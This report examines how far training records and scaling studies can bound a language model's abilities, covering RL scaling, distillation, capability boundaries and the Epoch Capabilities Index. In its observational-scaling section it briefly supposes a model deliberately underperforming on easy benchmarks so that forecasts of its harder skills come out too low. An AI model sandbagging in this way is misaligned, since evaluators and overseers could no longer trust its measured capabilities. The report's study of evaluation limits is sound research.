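Even a genuine and complete list can mislead a verifier if another model wrote some of the text, because an entry such as "synthetic science text" gives the subject but not what the text teaches. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the risky biology documents with false information, expecting training on them to further suppress the real knowledge. Instead, the training often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick up clues in the questions. If so, the models got better at guessing without learning the facts, but a verifier relying on the list would still have been wrong about which way the scores would move.

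Training on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, can pass on that model's skills, but which ones depends partly on the requests the stronger model refuses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain K3's weak hacking scores. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about attacking computer systems, so such outputs would contain little on the subject, and K3 could have gained general ability without much hacking skill. This is only a hypothesis. If it is right, K3's successor narrowed the gap within months, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training. Constantin reports that Moonshot itself says the new model is still behind the best closed ones. A verifier would need to know which model wrote the training text and what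 its developer had blocked, and would ideally have the text itself.

A model may also combine skills it learned from harmless material. Finding a flaw in a program requires knowing the programming language, how computers manage memory and how to test a guess, all of which ordinary programming courses teach. No entry in the data list would look suspicious, and removing all such material would ruin the model for legitimate programming. A data list is more useful when it contains something dangerous, such as a large collection of working exploits, because the verifier then knows which ability to test first.

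## Experiments on gains made after pretraining

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, gives a sense of how much ability developers add after pretraining. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.8, o1 (December 2024) at 142.3, and o3 (April 2025) at 146.8. The 12.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 is larger than the 7 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's own history shows nearly equal pretraining losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

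Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In preference tuning, it learns to give answers that people rate more highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests. Developers repeat these steps over many rounds, often on text the model has written. Users can then add ability without further training by giving the model more time to reason, tools such as a search engine, or scaffolding, which is software that divides a task into steps and passes work between copies of the model.

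### Later gains measured in pretraining compute

A calculator improves arithmetic scores and a search engine improves factual ones, so it is hard to say which helps more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score thanks to some enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

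compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues' clearest example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train. Since GPT-3 still scored lower, the compute-equivalent gain is more than 20. Fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining.

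They made similar estimates for the other sources of gain, using results that other researchers had published:

| Source | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | InstructGPT, tuned on demonstrations and human preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |
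| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Longer reasoning | Prompting a model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that writes programs | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
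| Distillation | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

A compute-equivalent gain depends on how much extra pretraining helps with the same task. If ten times the compute adds only 2 points to a score, an enhancement that adds 7 points has a gain of 10^3.5, or about 3,200. Extra pretraining probably does little to make a model follow instructions, so almost any improvement there has a very large compute-equivalent gain. The figure of 3,900 therefore does not mean that fine-tuning is hundreds of times more useful than tools.

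Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they are not confident in the individual figures. Most of the figures are lower bounds, because the published results rarely included an unenhanced model that exactly matched the enhanced one. Some enhancements work well together. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text produced a gain of over 67 on maths tests, and the gain rose to over 2,000 when the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one.

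These numbers are a problem for any rule based on pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on some test, it would match an unenhanced model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The models in Davidson and colleagues' survey came before o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from this change. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It then divided the compute at which the curve reached o1's score by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the gain was about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models,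 it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Training the models to reason probably added less than 20% to their training compute.

Models trained with reinforcement learning usually also reason for longer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI compared both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training and thinking time contributed roughly equally to the improvement. Because these gains multiply, a tenfold gain would mean about threefold from each. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain credited to training may have come from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the token count by a further 10 to 20.

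The estimate also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Epoch AI inferred from Anthropic's description of the model. A verifier with the training record could check this. But the record would not show how long the model will be allowed to think, because users and later developers decide that. In Epoch AI's comparison, larger thinking budgets tended to produce larger gains.

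The gains also vary between subjects. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken improved little, while competition maths improved a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress over time was also uneven. On three of four measures, reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure was based on WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

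Epoch AI suggests that developers have concentrated on maths and programming partly because a computer can check the answers. An automatic test can also confirm that a hacking attack worked, so a verifier should expect reinforcement learning to be able to improve hacking a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large lead over its predecessor on Moonshot's hacking test is consistent with this.

Distillation can pass some of these gains to a model that has had little reinforcement learning of its own. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained its general model V3 partly on outputs from an early version of its reasoning model R1. V3's own training compute therefore excludes some of the compute that contributed to its abilities.

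The benefit depends on how well the teacher suits the student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on 40,000 maths solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B got worse on every kind of task outside maths. Qwen3-14B also got worse on many of them but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Cheng and colleagues think it did better because its teacher came from the same family.

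### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

Pretraining has had scaling laws since 2020, but the first large study of them for reinforcement learning in language models came five years later. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They described it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

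R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000, leaving out the first 1,500 because early progress follows a different pattern. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off at about 0.65. The fitted ceilings of three identical smaller runs differed by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error.

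This accuracy depended on the formula. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean solving every problem. When the fit left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's prediction fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

The forecast also covered only a doubling of compute. A second run, on a much larger model, extended the range to a factor of just under three, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. OpenAI's pretraining forecasts for GPT-4 covered a factor of 1,000 or more. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast from an early stage because very different curves can start out almost the same. The table compares two invented curves, both with B = 1. The first has a maximum gain of 30 points and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a maximum gain of 60 points and C_mid = 21,000 GPU-hours.

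| GPU-hours | Gain on the first curve | Gain on the second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 2,000 | 5.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 100,000 | 27 points | 50 points |

Ordinary noise would hide the difference at 2,000 hours. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Most of their runs ended before the curve began to flatten, so they gave up on estimating the ceiling and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

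Some forecasts outside language models have reached further. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for agents in two game environments at up to 100 times the compute of the smaller runs. Elo ratings, which rank players by comparing their results, were much easier to predict than average game scores. The choice of metric therefore affects how predictable progress looks, as it does in pretraining.

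### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time to see which choices affect the ceiling. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The formula that turns rewards into adjustments to the model also had a large effect. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised the ceiling too. Other choices, such as how to normalise rewards, mostly changed how fast the model approached it.

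Several of these choices depended on one another. Once the researchers combined the best settings into one recipe, undoing any single setting barely changed the ceiling. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones, so a verifier can't assume that the method with the best early results will produce the strongest model.

Calling A a "ceiling" is misleading when a verifier needs an upper bound, because A is the highest pass rate that one training method would reach with one model and one set of problems. A verifier who fitted a curve to the lower-precision run would have found a limit of 0.52, but a small change to the arithmetic would have raised the pass rate above it. The developer could make that change after the verifier had approved the model.

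### Linking pretraining loss to the later score

Shen and colleagues studied both stages together, using chess because they could check every move exactly. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned some of them on examples of reasoning and applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. Their 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning support the formula

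R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. For a given model, each tenfold increase in C_RL therefore adds the same number of points, g, and models with more pretraining tokens gain more from each increase.

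Shen and colleagues ranked models by pretraining loss and by their score after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 and was higher with more reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern when they started reinforcement learning from 14 different points in the pretraining of a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they trained mainly on mathematical text.

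So pretraining loss is still informative after reinforcement learning, at least among models with the same pretraining data and later training. But the formula also requires C_RL, which a pretraining record does not contain. This omission may matter more as compute budgets grow. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

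### Transfer to other subjects

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts on the same kind of problem that the model had trained on. A verifier would usually want to forecast the effect on other abilities, such as how a year of training on programming tasks changes a model's ability to break into networks.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. A verifier who had studied only the Qwen model would have predicted the wrong direction of change for Gemma on those tasks.

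They also trained a second Qwen model with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of both Qwen runs, then extended the runs to 350 steps, almost doubling the compute. The forecasts were accurate for maths tests and for the average of all tests, but much less accurate for coding and planning. Later in training, the model trained only on maths kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute, while the one also trained on coding began to level off.

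Even within maths, a rising reward curve can mislead. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stopped improving.

### Does post-training only bring out what was already there?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. If they are right, a verifier could set an upper bound on what a model can solve after post-training by running its pretrained checkpoint. The verifier would let the checkpoint attempt each problem a thousand times and assume that the post-trained model can't solve the problems the checkpoint never solved.

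The main evidence for this view comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. Cheng and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems models solved in one attempt, but that with many attempts, the models solved more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their own comparisons, especially in maths, when they allowed 1,024 attempts. Their Qwen model also used fewer distinct strategies per problem after training, averaging 2.66 compared with 3.24 before.

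Post-training seems to add little factual knowledge. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models score almost as well as the best post-trained ones on knowledge tests, but far worse on hard maths and following instructions.

Other results point the opposite way. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, maths training that did not include the task raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. A verifier who had used the base model's 34% as an upper bound for the trained model would have been 17 points too low.

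Shen and colleagues found that, on easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. But it also often strengthened the wrong move, which helps explain why success over 16 attempts hardly improved in the larger models.

Both sides use imperfect tests. Answers to the AIME, a maths competition often used here, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. An untrained model can therefore appear to have an ability when it has only been lucky. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that the comparison can change when graders check the reasoning as well as the answer.

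The evidence for new strategies has a similar weakness. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. They also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that training can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common.

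The claim that post-training creates nothing new is almost impossible to refute if taken literally. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so even a brilliant proof could have come from the pretrained model. A verifier needs to know whether anyone could have found it by sampling. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and the pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it succeeds once in 10 billion attempts, so the verifier would see only failures. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 90% per step, the model succeeds 35% of the time without having learned any new step.

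Reinforcement learning can also produce great skill without human examples. Shen and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned entirely by playing against itself. They say language models can't yet do this, because they have far more possible actions and an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. In their own chess experiments, reinforcement learning achieved little when it started from a weakly pretrained model. Pretraining therefore limits how quickly later training can help, but nobody has shown how to turn this into a fixed limit on what the model can eventually do. Repeated attempts on a checkpoint still give a verifier only a lower bound on its capabilities, though a better one than a single attempt gives.

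### What a record of post-training would need

At a minimum, training records need to give a separate compute figure for each stage. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and note that OpenAI increased its compute for this stage more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A total for the whole model can hide such shifts. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores higher on the ECI, at 150.0 to GPT-4.5's 137.2.

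Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the company later clarified that this total includes post-training. The total doesn't show how much compute went to each stage.

The compute figure for reinforcement learning should include the model's attempts as well as its updates. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and 16 updated the model, so a record of the updates alone would miss most of the hardware used. The record should also include the compute of any other model that scores the attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts this scoring compute, and treats the number and length of attempts, the number of updates and the size of the model as competing uses of one compute budget.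 A distilled model's own compute can be tiny compared with its teacher's, which is another reason for the record to name the teacher.

A verifier also needs a list of the training environments, meaning the tasks, the tools available in them and the programs that score the results. Small additions to the tasks can change the effect of training. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 maths problems, training had the opposite effect on the share of problems in one coding test that the model solved at least once in many attempts. A heading such as "programming tasks" would not show whether the model had practised fixing security flaws or exploiting them.

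Reward curves should cover the whole run, including restarts and failed branches, and come with the settings that affect how high performance can go, such as batch size and numerical precision. They are more useful alongside scores on tasks not used in training. If the curve was still rising when the developer stopped, the verifier can infer that more of the same training would probably help, but not how much.

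Finally, the training record has to continue after release, because developers often change a model without changing its name. Epoch AI rates the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 at 139.3 and the May version at 141.7. It rates the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 and the October version at 134.1. The margins of error overlap for both pairs, but the Claude gain is more than half the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Each update needs its own entry, with the date, the compute and data used, and the version it started from.

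Even a complete record from the developer leaves out what other people do with the model. Davidson and colleagues point out that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as pretraining, so many more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one. They recommend a safety buffer, which means taking precautions while a model's measured abilities are still below the level considered dangerous. If an outsider could improve the model on the dangerous task as much as ten times the pretraining compute would (a compute-equivalent gain of 10), the buffer would have to be at least that large.

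## Studies of many released models

Researchers who can't repeat a developer's training runs can still collect hundreds or thousands of models that others have trained, look up how much compute each one took, and compare that with its scores. This costs little, and the scores already reflect any post-training. However, two models trained with the same compute may differ in data, architecture, post-training and age, so these studies show what developers have achieved so far but not why.

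David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) predicted BIG-Bench scores directly from compute. According to Apollo Research, Owen could predict average performance over many tasks but not performance on individual tasks, much as Gadre and colleagues found with models they had trained themselves. Owen also pooled models from different developers, although some developers get more capable models from the same compute than others.

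### A separate line for each model family

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) dealt with this difference by treating each model family separately. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The study used about 100 public models.

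Ruan and colleagues began with a table of scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so much of the table is redundant. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores, called components, that best capture the differences between models. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised maths and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%.

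They then related the components to compute. Within a family, the first component S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log₁₀ C + ν,

where θ and ν differ from family to family. The last step converts the components into a score on the target task with an S-shaped curve that all families share. With only one component, it would be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α))).

For example, suppose β = 2 and α = −3, and two families both have θ = 1, but ν is −22 for family A and −21.5 for family B. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP then has S = 1 in family A and S = 1.5 in family B, which gives scores of 27% and 50%. A model in family A would need 3.2 times as much compute to reach 50%. A verifier who knew only the training compute could not tell which score to expect.

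Ruan and colleagues fitted the method to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested it on 30 trained with more. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many models below the original limit already had near-perfect scores.

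The method predicted the larger models' scores well on all four tasks, often from models that did only slightly better than guessing. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before some of the test models existed. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions still held. They argue that some apparent jumps come from having too few models. With only five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a break.

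They also forecast how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, taking a series of actions to complete a task. They used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and left the top 10% of models out of each fit. The forecasts for GPT-4 were accurate even though the remaining models were clearly weaker, and the forecast for Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench was also accurate. Programming scores had a large influence on the forecasts for both collections.

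These results are less useful to a verifier than they appear, because the forecasts start from the strong model's own benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues did not need GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI had not published, but they did need its scores on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval, as they clarified in a later version of the paper. The accurate forecasts therefore show that scores on easy tests predict scores on harder ones. If a model deliberately did badly on the easy tests, the forecast for the harder ones would also be too low.

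To forecast from training records alone, a verifier would have to extend the family's straight line. That requires at least two tested models from the same family and a new model that follows the same recipe, so it can't be done for the first model of a new family. An incomplete compute figure can also put a family's line in the wrong place. Microsoft's small Phi models looked unusually efficient in the study, probably because the count left out the compute that other models used to write Phi's training text.

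Ruan and colleagues got almost the same curves for maths problems from 12 well-chosen models as from all 47, so a verifier could apply the method to a new test without running many models on it. But they studied mostly simple prompting and basic agent software, and did not test whether the curves hold after fine-tuning on the task or with much longer reasoning.

### A boundary around the best models

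Zhang and colleagues came closer to estimating the upper bound that a verifier needs. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed, which they call a capability boundary. Their data covered about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. Roughly 5,000 results came from existing evaluations, mainly the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. They tested the rest themselves.

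An ordinary curve fit would run through the middle of the data. To find the upper edge, Zhang and colleagues used a lopsided penalty called pinball loss. If a model scores d points above the curve, the penalty is 0.98d, and if it scores d points below, the penalty is only 0.02d. Missing a strong model therefore costs 49 times as much as overestimating a weak one, and the total penalty is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. The curve itself is

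boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C))),

where y₀ is the level at very low compute, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. C counts only the base model's pretraining compute. The effects of post-training appear in the scores.

The estimated boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOP were:

| Test | Boundary | Did it hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | mostly, after an early rise |
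| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 53.9% | no, it kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning in several steps) | 53.5% | yes |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 42.4% | yes |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries lasted by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and counted how many models from the next period stayed below it. On four of the six tests, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

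An error of 2 percentage points could mean that 4% of new models exceeded the boundary, twice the expected 2%. That would still satisfy the verifier in the earlier example, who could tolerate a chance of just under 5%, but only if the model under inspection were typical of the group that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Compute also added less information than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues compared their curve with a flat boundary, which gave every model the same limit regardless of compute. Across all six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was off by an average of 3.6 percentage points for the flat boundary and 2.2 for the curve. The curve's pinball loss on new models was only about a fifth lower than the flat boundary's.

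Zhang and colleagues got more encouraging results from a longer test, which evaluated about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard and were released from April 2024 to March 2026. These included new families such as Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The old boundaries generally stayed above even the best new scores, except on MATH Level 5. This is fairly good evidence that compute limits what ordinary post-training can achieve in knowledge and general reasoning for openly released models.

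### Why the boundary isn't yet a ceiling

The mathematics results show how badly such a limit can fail. In a separate analysis by model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the MATH Level 5 boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of both increases may have come from training on more text, which uses more compute. But by the 6ND rule, a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 13 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 53.9% in the table may already be far too low for a model trained with recent methods.

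Reinforcement learning suits hacking as well as maths, so a verifier should expect a boundary for hacking to move more like the one for MATH Level 5 than the one for MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues did not test this prediction.

They warn that a new training recipe or architecture could put models above the boundary at the same compute. Their method would reveal this when too many models in the next period exceeded the old boundary, and they would then fit a new one. That works well for someone planning a training budget but may be too late for a verifier, since the first model to use the new recipe could be the dangerous one.

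The tests over time also stayed within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, while a verifier's hardest case is a model with more compute than any before it. The S-shaped curve always levels off, but the largest models in the data largely determine where, and a few stronger models could raise that point. Among base models with at least ten entries on the leaderboard in any period, the largest had 72 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model. The boundaries also tended to fail at middle and high compute, where a verifier most needs them to hold.

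Zhang and colleagues also looked at leading commercial models with compute estimates, a much smaller group. Their scores on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute, but their scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME showed no visible gain.

Many of the leaderboard entries are also small changes to the same few models. Variants of Llama 3 8B alone account for 633 of the entries in the four periods, and there are far fewer independent training recipes than checkpoints. A leading company with a large post-training budget is not a random draw from this group. If its methods usually put its models in the top 2%, the boundary will usually be too low for them.

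Zhang and colleagues had good reasons to use the 98th percentile instead of the highest score. The highest score tends to rise as more people submit models, even if methods don't improve. The highest score can also come from a model trained on the test questions. One variant of Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best variants of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause. A budget planner can ignore such an outlier, but a verifier has to find out whether it comes from leaked answers or a better method, because the two look the same in a table of scores.

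Even a reliable boundary would apply only to the tests used to draw it. Zhang and colleagues reduced their six tests to three components, as Ruan and colleagues had done. Only the first component clearly rose with compute, while the other two were almost flat. Compute therefore indicates a model's general level much better than its particular strengths.

### Release date against compute

Apollo Research compared compute with an even simpler predictor, the date on which a developer released the model. It used 38 models and repeatedly fitted each method to older ones before forecasting newer ones. Some methods went straight to the test score. Others first predicted an Elo rating, based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or the first component from Ruan and colleagues' method. The table gives typical errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points:

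| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably did better than compute in the two-step methods because it reflects improved training methods as well as growing compute. This result applies to leading models and comes from a small sample. Release date does not distinguish small new models from large ones, and when Apollo Research predicted scores for all models, including weaker ones, compute was the better predictor, with a typical error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date.

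In February 2025, Apollo Research used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. It did not use compute, because most leading developers no longer published it. The forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, were 54% with simple agent software and 87% with the best available. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they were 55% and 66%. The forecast for RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks, was 0.73, where 1 matches human experts.

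A published score for January 2026 is a fair test of these forecasts only if the agent software is comparable. A result of 75% on SWE-Bench Verified would mean that the first forecast was much too low if the agent was simple, or that the second was too high if the agent was the best available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with Apollo Research's simple agent and 62% with the best public one, even though the model and its training record were the same.

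Apollo Research expected agents to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but its 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. It warned that its forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models such as o1.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

All of these methods need some measure of general ability, and individual benchmarks are poor long-term measures because models soon solve nearly every question. The ECI gets around this by linking easy and hard benchmarks through models that have taken both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that

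score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise with ability. When A equals D, the model scores 50%. If s is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 12%.

Ho and colleagues estimated A, D and s by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models were tested on only some of the benchmarks, so the scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

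The published index stretches and shifts the scale so that these two models score 130 and 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. One original unit is therefore about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 has an ability of 2.51, which converts to 146.7, close to its published score of 146.8.

Ho and colleagues also used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how ability rises with compute when methods and data stay the same. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. Estimates for the individual generations ranged from about 7 to 11 points, each based on only four models. These estimates exclude yearly improvements in training methods, which raise the ability achieved with a given amount of compute.

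They also found that a straight line fitted to the abilities of leading models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model, a kind that Apollo Research had also been unable to account for.

For a verifier, the main weakness of the ECI is that it reduces each model to one number. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better on SWE-Bench Verified than their general ability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ a lot in programming skill. A limit on the index would not prevent a developer from building a model that was average overall but exceptional at hacking. The index's estimates of benchmark difficulty are also least certain for the hardest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them,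 and such scores give little information about how hard a benchmark is.

### Do the units mean anything?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that an increase from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not be as large as one from 140 to 150, because no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Both can rank models or people sensibly, but the distances between them depend on an assumption in the formula.

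Suppose three models score 50%, 75% and 95% on the same test. If s is 1, the S-shaped curve in Ho and colleagues' method puts the second model 1.10 units above the first and the third 1.85 units above the second, so the second gap is larger. With a straight line from 0% to 100%, the first gap is larger, at 25 points compared with 20. We can't tell from the data which is right. Lewis points to a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line explained 86.8%.

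Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, since the ECI is almost perfectly correlated with the models' rank order. A more serious concern is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, all of which reasoning models are good at. Lewis estimates that scores on the newer benchmarks also rise about 1.5 times as steeply with ability as scores on older ones. The acceleration that Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared could therefore come partly from the choice of tests. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the newer tests really were steeper and the method had corrected for it.

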